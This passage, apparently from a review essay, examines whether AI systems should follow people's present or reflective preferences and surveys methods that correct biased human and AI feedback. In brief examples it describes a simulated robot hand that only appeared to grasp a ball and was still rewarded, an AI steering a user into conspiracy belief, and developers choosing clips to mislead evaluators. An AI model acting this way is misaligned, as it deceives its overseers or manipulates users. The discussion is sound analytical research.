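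The challenge also applies when a modeller has to decide which of a person's actual desires to keep. Sobel discusses two philosophers who avoid idealization by being selective in this way. Donald Hubin counts only what a person wants for its own sake and whatever would really bring it about. Robert Noggle favours desires with which the person identifies more strongly. Enoch replies that they need a rationale just as idealizers do, because they must explain why some desires count and others don't. A modeller who filters out an addict's urges needs one too. Correcting for menu order discards none of the diner's desires, since she presumably has no desire for first-listed dishes as such. But the addict does want the drug, so a modeller who sides with his wish to stop is ranking one of his desires above another.

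The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked the difference between two uses of idealization. A theorist can use it to work out what a person values, or to decide which of her values determine her good. Correcting the diner's slips is the first use and needs little defence. Replacing her concern for the birds with the concern she would have after a month of reading is much closer to the second.

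### What full information might do to a person

Sobel's answer also sets a demanding standard, because it gives authority to desires based on a completely accurate sense of what each option would be like. Several philosophers, including Sobel, have doubted that anyone could have this. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. To compare all her possible first kisses, a person would have to experience them one after another, but after the first she could no longer experience the rest as someone who had never kissed anyone.

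Connie Rosati raises a similar problem about whole lives. Appreciating a hermit's life from the inside may require a hermit's temperament and some ignorance of what he is missing, while appreciating a politician's life may require quite different traits. Anyone who could take in all these lives at once would be very unlike the person whose good is in question, and it isn't clear why that person should accept such a judge. This is a serious objection to requiring full information, but it has less force against a month of reading and conversation, which would leave the diner recognizably herself.

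David Velleman points out that someone can present the same facts in many ways. The diner could read how much floor each bird has, look at a photograph or stand in the shed and smell it. All three could be accurate but might move her by different amounts. Brandt's requirement that she bring the facts vividly to mind doesn't settle which presentation to use, and she could also picture the roast chicken vividly.

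Vivid knowledge can also make people worse by their own standards. Allan Gibbard imagines an honest civil servant who would be corrupted if he vividly realized what bribes could do for him. A defender of full information could require him to picture the harm of corruption just as vividly. That might keep him honest, but he might still be moved more by money that would all be his than by harm spread thinly over thousands of strangers. Even if he were, it seems wrong to conclude that he should take bribes.

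Peter Railton's account of a person's good avoids some of these difficulties by making the informed self an adviser to the actual one. A fully informed diner doesn't need a book about poultry farming, but she could still want her actual self to read one. An informed civil servant could likewise advise his actual self not to dwell on what the money would buy.

But the adviser has to want the right things for the person he advises. The informed civil servant gives good advice if he still values honesty, but he may tell his actual self to take the money if vivid knowledge has corrupted him. An adviser who has changed a great deal might also dismiss the actual person's projects as trivial. Railton's remedy allows for differences in what the two selves know and need, but we still need to know which changes in values an adviser can undergo without losing his authority.

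### Two orders of reflection

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a machine with its goal written in one identifiable place. Engineers could make it more intelligent and check that its goal stayed the same. People's beliefs, values and habits of thought are too entangled for that, so nobody can simply improve a person's reasoning while holding her values fixed. If her values are whatever a good process of reflection would produce, there is also no independent answer to test the process against.

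Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This improved self's ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in intricate patterns, and it can't explain to him what is appealing about them. Carlsmith can create either that world or one full of happy puppies, and the improved self says that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious that he can't, or it may have lost touch with everything he cares about.

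In a more ordinary example, he imagines a novel that tends to turn its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. His idealized preferences are selfish if his idealized self has read the book and generous if not. After reading it, the altruist would say it had opened his eyes, whether it had enlightened or brainwashed him.

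The same problem could arise in the diner's month of reflection without any unusual book. Suppose she visits the shed and also has a long talk with the farmer, who is honest and explains what cheap chicken means to families with little money. The first experience affects how she takes the second. If she sees the shed first, she is shocked, and the farmer then seems to be making excuses. If she talks to the farmer first, she gets used to thinking of the birds as livestock, and the shed is roughly what she expected. As before, w is how much the birds' treatment matters to her. It starts at 0.6, and chicken's lead is 1 − w once she knows the facts.

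| Order | w after the first experience | w after both | Chicken's lead | The dish she favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shed, then farmer | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.8 | Lentils |
| Farmer, then shed | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Chicken |

She has the same facts at the end of either path and has made no mistake in reasoning. Each version of her can also dismiss the other as too upset to think clearly or too used to the idea to feel anything. She can't try both orders and compare them, because after the first attempt neither experience would be new. A modeller who somehow knew both results could average them and get −0.1, a very slight preference for lentils. But the decision to weight the two orders equally would be his, much as it was the modeller's with the displays of cake and fruit.

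Carlsmith sees problems with three ways of finding the correct procedure. The first is to claim that one procedure, such as acquiring full information, is best whatever a person's attitudes. Full information prevents mistakes about means, but people usually want idealization to do more, such as settle conflicts between their values. The second is to use whichever procedure the diner's present attitudes favour. Those attitudes may not favour either order, though, and it is unclear why her opinions about how to think should have more authority than her opinions about chicken. The third is to ask the idealized diner which procedure was right, but identifying the idealized diner already requires a procedure.

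Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves can't provide the fixed, authoritative standard that people hope for. A person can treat what her idealized selves would want as advice, and trust some of them more than others, but the decision is still hers. His argument would matter less in practice if most reasonable procedures led to the same preference. If the diner would choose lentils after almost any month of careful and honest reflection, the order of events hardly matters, and she has a good reason to take the result seriously. Nobody knows how often reflection converges like this. The deliberative polls can't show it, because each participant went through only one version of the weekend.

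### Present wishes and later regrets

Developers have to build systems before this debate is settled, and one argument for working from people's present preferences is that people can check the result. If a system tells the diner that she seems to prefer chicken, she can say that it is wrong. She can't easily correct a claim about what she would want after a month of thought, because the developer can answer any objection by saying that she hasn't reflected enough. The check is imperfect, since most participants in Wu's experiment accepted chatbot replies that they had earlier rejected. But it is still much better than none, especially when a company might profit from deciding what its users would want if they were wiser.

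The other argument is about respect for the diner, who is an adult ordering her own dinner. If a waiter brought her lentils because he had calculated that she would come to want them, she would be right to object, even if he was correct. Some philosophers go further and say it is wrong to disregard what someone keenly wants now, even if she would lose interest on learning more. For instance, part of the pleasure of a new friendship comes from not yet knowing the friend well, so a fully informed point of view may be the wrong one for judging the friendship.

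The opposite risk is holding people to views they would outgrow, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. An assistant that accurately learned a fifteen-year-old's tastes and opinions, and then chose what he read and whom he met for the next ten years, might keep him from outgrowing important ones. Even so, he could check all its estimates of his preferences and find them correct.

These arguments don't apply equally to every decision. The diner can order something else tomorrow, so a system that gives her what she now prefers does her little harm if she later changes her mind. When a decision is hard to reverse, or affects what she will come to believe, her present preferences are a weaker basis for it. Acting on a forecast of her reflective preferences is also risky in these cases, because a decision based on a wrong forecast would be just as hard to undo. It is often better to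 delay the decision or leave other options open.

A person could also reflect in small steps and approve each one before taking it. She then doesn't have to trust a distant self she can't understand, and she can stop whenever she no longer likes where she is going. However, each step can change the values she uses to judge the next, so a long series of steps can take her somewhere she would have refused to go at the start.

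### Judging by later endorsement

Developers could instead wait and see whether people are glad of what a system did. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a version of this test as one of several limits on what an AI system may do. The test compares what happened to a person with other readily available courses, using the preferences she has at the end. If she strongly prefers one of the alternatives, the system has exceeded the limit. The test is clearly appealing for someone like the regretful smoker.

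A manipulated person may also be glad, so the test can do very badly by itself. One example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. By the scores that Carroll and colleagues gave him, he is glad to have been left alone if the system does nothing, and glad to have been converted if it shows him conspiracies every time, so both policies pass the test.

Derek, the would-be poet, has the opposite problem. If the assistant makes him a poet, he will dislike the life and wish it hadn't, but he may always wish it had helped if it leaves him alone. Both policies could fail, so the test gives no guidance.

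Besides endorsement, *Constructive Alignment* requires people's changing preferences to be coherent, rest on sound beliefs and stay within a bound on manipulation. The requirement of sound beliefs would help Bob, whose conversion consists largely of believing false things. The coherence requirement might not, because a thoroughly converted Bob could have fewer inner conflicts than before. In harder cases, such as when a campaigner and a farmer each tell the diner only true things but choose different ones, the main safeguard has to be the bound on manipulation. To set that bound, someone must already have decided which influences are legitimate, which is much the same as deciding which kinds of reflection to trust.

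Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter test, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by each of a person's possible reward functions. This protects Bob, because his natural self objects to the conspiracies. It also leaves Diana on the couch, because when she is tired she objects to the nudge that she would later welcome. *Constructive Alignment* observes that doing nothing always passes this test, so a system that followed it would often do nothing.

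It may help to ask whether the person agreed to the process, as well as whether she likes the result. Bill signed up for his music class knowing that it might change what he cared about, but nobody asked Bob. A test of prior consent therefore distinguishes their cases, which a test of later endorsement does not. It would also permit Diana's nudges if she had chosen the trainer on a day when she had some energy. But people can be talked into consenting, and many changes that they rightly value come from a book or a conversation that they never expected to affect them.

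### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject both what people want now and what they would want on reflection as targets for AI systems. They argue that preferences change too much over time and between contexts to guide a system with a broad range of tasks, and that it is unclear what it means to align a system with a person whose preferences conflict. The standard theory of rational choice doesn't help, because it requires preferences to be consistent but gives no way to judge which ones are acceptable. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards appropriate to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. For a system with a narrow job, these would be standards for doing that job well, and for a general-purpose assistant, they would describe what a good assistant does.

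A developer could therefore specify how a good assistant should treat the diner without knowing whether she would choose lentils on reflection. The assistant would order the chicken she asked for. It might mention the shed if she had said she cared how her food was raised, but it wouldn't pester her about it every evening or hide articles on poultry farming to keep her ordering chicken. A therapy chatbot would need different standards. Charlie's chatbot should not simply encourage the unhealthy patterns of thought he endorses, for the same reason a human therapist shouldn't.

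A practical advantage of the proposal is that people who disagree about what is good for the diner may still agree about how her assistant should behave. Human professions already work partly this way. A doctor can explain a treatment and respect a refusal without first working out whether the patient would accept the treatment after years of reflection.

Role standards still depend partly on preferences, however. An assistant has to work out what the diner is asking for, which requires some account of her slips. The standards must also specify when it should question a request and when it should carry it out, so choosing those rules still involves choosing between her present and reflective preferences. The people who negotiate the rules will bring their own preferences, which may be uninformed or shaped by the systems they are trying to govern. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an agreement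 that promotes mutual benefit and limits harm among people whose values differ. Such an agreement could be fair and still contain rules that the people who negotiated it would reject after more thought, so there would need to be a way to revise it.

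## What AI training methods recover when they correct human feedback

However people settle those rules, developers still have to train a system on human feedback, and several recent methods correct that feedback. They differ in what they take as the right answer. For example, most people get the Linda problem wrong, while a good AI judge would get it right. Developers using one method from 2026 would discount people's answer as biased, while those using another would adjust the AI judge's answer to match people's, though the researchers in both cases call this debiasing.

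### Discounting comparisons that look biased

Horter and colleagues change how developers use the rationality parameter, β, in the standard choice formula. Developers usually give every comparison the same β. Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own, using an AI judge's estimate, D, of the probability that bias influenced the choice:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

Here t is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around that point. If t were 0.5 and k were 10, a comparison with a D of 0.1 would get a β of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 would get 0.02. A β near zero means the choice is almost random, so the second comparison would hardly affect the fitted scores.

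The judge assesses the answer a person chose as well as the question. Someone with statistical training who solves the Linda problem keeps nearly full weight, even though the question invites a mistake. This matters because lowering β reduces a comparison's influence but does not reverse it, so the right answer has to come from people who avoided the mistake. Suppose three of four people pick the biased answer. With a β of 1 for everyone, the fitted scores put that answer ahead by about 1.1 points. With a β of 0.02 for those three and 0.98 for the fourth, the unbiased answer leads by about 3.5 points.

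Horter and colleagues tested this on two collections of questions that tend to trigger cognitive biases. The larger has about 29,000 cases and covers 29 biases. They simulated the labels instead of using human annotators, usually making the biased answer win three times as often as the correct one. They fitted a reward function to these labels, used it to train a small language model and compared the model's answers with the answer key. Before this training, the model was right 42.4% of the time.

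| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The gains depended on how accurately the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, adjusting β raised the score by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. For four biases where it did little better than chance, the gain was at most 1 point. Before the final test, Horter and colleagues used the answer key to choose k and t, and used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

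The researchers want to recover the preference that a bias hides, which would be a de-noised preference. But they measured whether the model gave correct answers, and their simulated annotators had no preferences to recover. This difference hardly matters for a probability question, because anyone who wants the right answer would accept the correct one once she understood it. It matters more for sunk costs, which are among the biases in the smaller collection. Someone who finishes a dull novel because she is already halfway through may be making a mistake, or she may dislike leaving things unfinished.

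Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI judge overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism, but reply that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good answer for the Linda problem but less convincing for the novel, because an experiment can show that past costs influence people without showing that they are wrong to care about them.

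### Correcting AI labels towards human ones

Many developers now use AI judges in place of some human raters because AI labels are cheaper. These judges tend to favour longer answers, answers that come first and answers from models like themselves. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) correct these biases with a smaller set of human labels, which they treat as the truth.

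Their main method builds on direct preference optimization, in which developers train a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. Training minimizes a loss, a number that is lower the better the model fits the labels. The correction has three steps:

1. Calculate the loss on the large set of AI labels.
2. For the comparisons that people have also labelled, calculate the loss once with the AI's labels and once with people's. The difference estimates the error that the AI judge introduces.
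3. Subtract this difference from the loss in the first step.

The same idea works for a simple percentage. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. People label 500 of these and pick the longer answer in 55%, while the judge picked it in 71% of the same 500. The judge's rate is 16 points too high, so the corrected figure for the whole set is 54%. Xia and colleagues also show that developers need fewer human labels when the judge rarely disagrees with people.

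The method was tested on existing sets of comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped at random to imitate a poor AI judge. The original labels were then restored for 20% of the comparisons. The table shows how often an automatic evaluator preferred the trained model's text to a reference text.

| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | Mixed labels, corrected | Original labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
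| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries of forum posts | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Replies to users | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |

The correction recovered most of the performance lost to the bad labels. But the labels were flipped at random, so these results are weak evidence about a judge who systematically prefers longer responses. A more realistic experiment used a weak AI model as the judge and a stronger one in place of people. The two agreed on only 62% of comparisons. Correcting the weak model's labels raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when the strong model supplied every label. The strong model also did the final scoring. An AI model also replaced people in the film-review task, but humans supplied the original labels for the summaries and replies.

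If the method works perfectly, developers get the answers people would have given, including their slips and biases. For example, if an AI judge avoided the common mistake in the Linda problem, the method would put it back. To estimate what people would prefer without these errors, developers would still need a model of the errors people make. The method makes most sense where people's own answers are a good enough standard, such as when they say which of two summaries they find clearer.

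### What evaluators think an AI did

In an early experiment with human feedback, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting such feedback based on what evaluators believed they saw. The robot would then learn that they wanted it to grasp the ball.

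Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as whether a program works and whether it has a security flaw. In their model, an evaluator multiplies how much of each feature she believes is present by how much she values it, and her feedback is the total. To find what the behaviour is really worth to her, developers keep her values the same and replace the amounts she believes are present with the actual amounts.

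Suppose a rater gives a program a score of 5 because it works, but misses a security flaw in it. From this score alone, developers cannot tell how she feels about flaws, and she might even like them. She then gives −3 to a second program that works but has a flaw she notices. If developers know what she believed about each program, they can infer that she gives 5 points for a working program and subtracts 8 for a flaw. The first program should therefore also score −3.

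She was wrong about the first program, but developers can still recover her values. Lang and Forré prove that this is possible in general if her beliefs about the behaviour she sees are varied enough. That means it must be possible to build the features of any real behaviour by adding and subtracting multiples of the combinations of features she believed she saw.

This method most clearly aims at an informed preference, because it corrects the evaluator's beliefs and keeps her values fixed. But Lang and Forré offer only theory and worked examples, with no experiment. To use the method, developers would have to know which features an evaluator cares about and what she believed about each one. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify this exactly, and they suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might be a workable substitute.

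### What evaluators think an AI can do

An evaluator may also see correctly what an AI system did but misjudge what it will do next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Sylee Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. An evaluator who expects perfect driving will prefer the short road. If the car is less skilful after training than she expects, her feedback may lead it to take that road and drive off the cliff.

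Dandekar and colleagues change the choice formula so that an action's score depends on how the evaluator expects the AI to behave afterwards. They first tested how wrong expectations affect training, using simulated evaluators and an agent on a 7-by-7 grid with cliffs. The agent made random moves a fixed share of the time, and the evaluators assumed either the right share or a wrong one. The table shows the average reward the agent earned after training.

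| Share of random moves the evaluator assumed | Agent made no random moves | Agent moved at random half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | −8.45 |
| Half | 3.47 | −7.36 |

Accurate assumptions usually gave the best results, but not always. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, evaluators who assumed perfect control got an average reward of 3.11 from it, compared with 1.47 for evaluators who knew the true rate.

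They also tested whether people's expectations affect their feedback. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. The analysis used 46 from each group, and only the answers they were extremely confident about. People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed clearly from the people who had seen no video.

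Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators how an AI system performs before asking for their feedback. This also aims at an informed preference, but it corrects a person's beliefs before she answers rather than adjusting her answers afterwards. It is more likely to change her values. A video of a car crashing may teach her that the car is clumsy, but it may also make her mind crashes more. Participants who saw the crashes described the car's skills less favourably, which suggests that at least their beliefs changed.

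Developers could use the same technique to mislead evaluators by showing only the best drives or only the worst. Dandekar and colleagues therefore distinguish calibration from manipulation by whether the clips are representative of how the system behaves. That is a sensible rule for beliefs, though even a representative clip can sway people by being vivid.

### Reflecting before the reward function exists

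In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) have people think about a value before an AI system learns it from them. They accept that people construct many preferences when they face something new, and try to help people construct them more carefully.

In their first study, 21 people judged whether a simulated agent was respectful as it picked apples in a small area shared with three others. Each participant commented on a few varied examples. A language model, GPT-3.5, then predicted which features mattered to her and suggested others for her to consider. She replied and could revise her comments, then explained her view of the example for which the model's prediction was least certain. The model used the whole conversation to evaluate new cases on her behalf, as her personal reward function. The dialogue took about 16 minutes on average.

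Participants then labelled 50 scenarios themselves. Blair and colleagues compared each person's labels with the judgments of their personal reward function and of a version built without the reflective dialogue. The version with dialogue scored 68% and the one without it scored 59%, where guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine people considered moral dilemmas for a driverless car, and the scores were 65% with dialogue and 53% without. With so few people, the size of that gain is uncertain, with an estimated range of 4 to 27 points. An ordinary neural network trained on 30 of each person's labels did better on the car dilemmas, at 79%, but scored only 59% in the first study, which was about respect.

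Participants gave all these labels after the dialogue, so the conversation may have told the model more about views they already held, or it may have changed their views in ways that only the model that had the conversation could take into account. The interviews suggest that some views did change, since several people revised what they meant by respect after the system suggested features they hadn't considered. For example, someone who began by asking only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard might have come to care whether it picked up litter first.

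Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether a person has stable preferences before building a personal reward model for them. The dialogue with GPT-3.5 may have helped create the preferences that the reward function then learned. Those preferences are best described as what a person wants after brief, guided reflection. They count as idealized preferences only if 15 minutes with GPT-3.5 is a good way to reflect, and the accuracy scores can't show whether it is.

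### Aspirations and outside standards

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that developers should not train AI systems to follow aggregated human preferences. People say they want AI systems to be accurate and honest, but they often give higher ratings to individual replies that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan would instead train AI systems to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Developers would use people's preferences to settle what these requirements leave open, such as an assistant's tone or how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

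People already hold many of these aspirations, so following them instead of people's ratings resembles siding with the addict's wish to stop. But whether an AI system has met these aspirations does not depend on anyone's preferences. A claim about vaccination rates is true or false whatever raters think of it. Developers would check accuracy with forecasting scores, for example, and competence by results, such as whether a business plan produced a business.

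Kazeev and Phan's proposal differs from Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which ultimately defers to what humanity would want under better conditions, because it would not let even those wishes override honesty. For example, patients may stick to a treatment better if they are overconfident in it. If an improved humanity approved of kind lies that keep patients on treatment, an AI system following Yudkowsky's proposal would lie to them, but one following Kazeev and Phan's would not. Kazeev and Phan add that accuracy and competence, which developers can measure today, are already part of what Yudkowsky means by knowing more and thinking faster.

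However, preferences are still needed when advice is judged by outside standards. Kazeev and Phan point out that one could judge advice about education by its effect on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they would choose among these according to the user's goal. An adviser then has to find out what that goal is and decide whether to follow the goal the user has now or the one the user would have on reflection.

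| Proposal | What it corrects | Standard of correctness | What it aims to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horter and colleagues | Biased human choices | Answer keys | De-noised preference, though the tests measure correct answers |
| Xia and colleagues | Errors in AI labels | Human labels | What people would have answered, with their own errors |
| Lang and Forré | False beliefs about what an AI did | What it actually did | Informed preference |
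| Dandekar and colleagues | False beliefs about what an AI can do | What it can actually do | Informed preference |
| Blair and colleagues | Answers given without much thought | Answers after a dialogue | Preference after brief reflection |
| Kazeev and Phan | Ratings that reward falsehood or flattery | Facts, results, honesty and law | Stated aspirations, with outside limits on other preferences |

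### A before-and-after test

None of these experiments measured the same people's preferences before and after reflection, so they can't show how close a corrected preference comes to a reflective one. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) raises the related concern that RLHF relies on judgments people make during an interaction, often before they have seen the consequences of the AI's answer.

Researchers could run a more direct test with 100 two-choice questions. They would ask one person every question several times, changing the order and layout so that she couldn't just repeat answers from memory. After she had reflected, they would ask her every question several times again. The figures below are invented.

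| Answers before reflection | Answers after reflection | Questions | Matches for a perfect de-noiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable and unchanged | 70 | 70 |
| Wavering | Settled | 18 | 0 to 18 |
| Stable | Consistently reversed | 12 | 0 |

A perfect de-noiser trained on her first answers would recover what she favoured at the time. It would match her reflective answers on the 70 questions where her answer stayed the same and get all 12 reversed ones wrong. Its score on the other 18 depends on why she wavered. If she leaned slightly towards one answer on each question and reflection confirmed it, the de-noiser could match all 18 and score 88 out of 100. If she had no leaning, it would match about half of them and score about 79.

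With a score of 88, all 12 errors would be on questions where reflection had overturned a settled view. The overall score could be mistaken for success, so researchers should report the three groups separately. They should also repeat the test with people who wait just as long without guided reflection, because some may reverse their answers anyway.

They would need to repeat each question enough times to distinguish a reversal from luck. Suppose they ask it five times before and five times after, and call an answer stable if it comes up at least four times out of five. Someone who answers at random would appear to reverse about 7% of the time. Requiring all five answers to agree cuts this to about 0.2%, but then someone who gives her preferred answer 90% of the time would not count as stable in about 41% of sets of five.

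To help separate informed from idealized preferences, researchers could give the person the relevant facts and ask the questions again before having her discuss and think about them at length. Suppose 5 of the 12 answers reverse once she has the facts, and the other 7 only after the discussion. A method that corrected her beliefs perfectly could get those 5 right but would probably miss the other 7. The division would be rough, since learning a fact can also change what someone cares about.

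The result would also depend on when researchers asked the final questions. *Constructive Alignment* makes the same point about judging an AI system by whether people later endorse its actions, because they may endorse an action after a month and regret it after a year. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues likewise expect that people's answers could change more over periods longer than their study.

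Even a well-run test can't show whether the reflection was good. If an AI system led it, the system's suggestions may have caused some of the 12 reversals, and the new answers could be just as stable as answers she reached alone. Researchers could ask other people to reflect with a different AI system, with a friend or by themselves, and see whether the same questions reverse. If people reached the same answers with different AI systems, that would be weak evidence of good reflection if the systems had learned from similar text and feedback, because they might all push people in the same direction. If developers then trained a new assistant on the reflective answers, it would learn views that an earlier assistant had helped to form.
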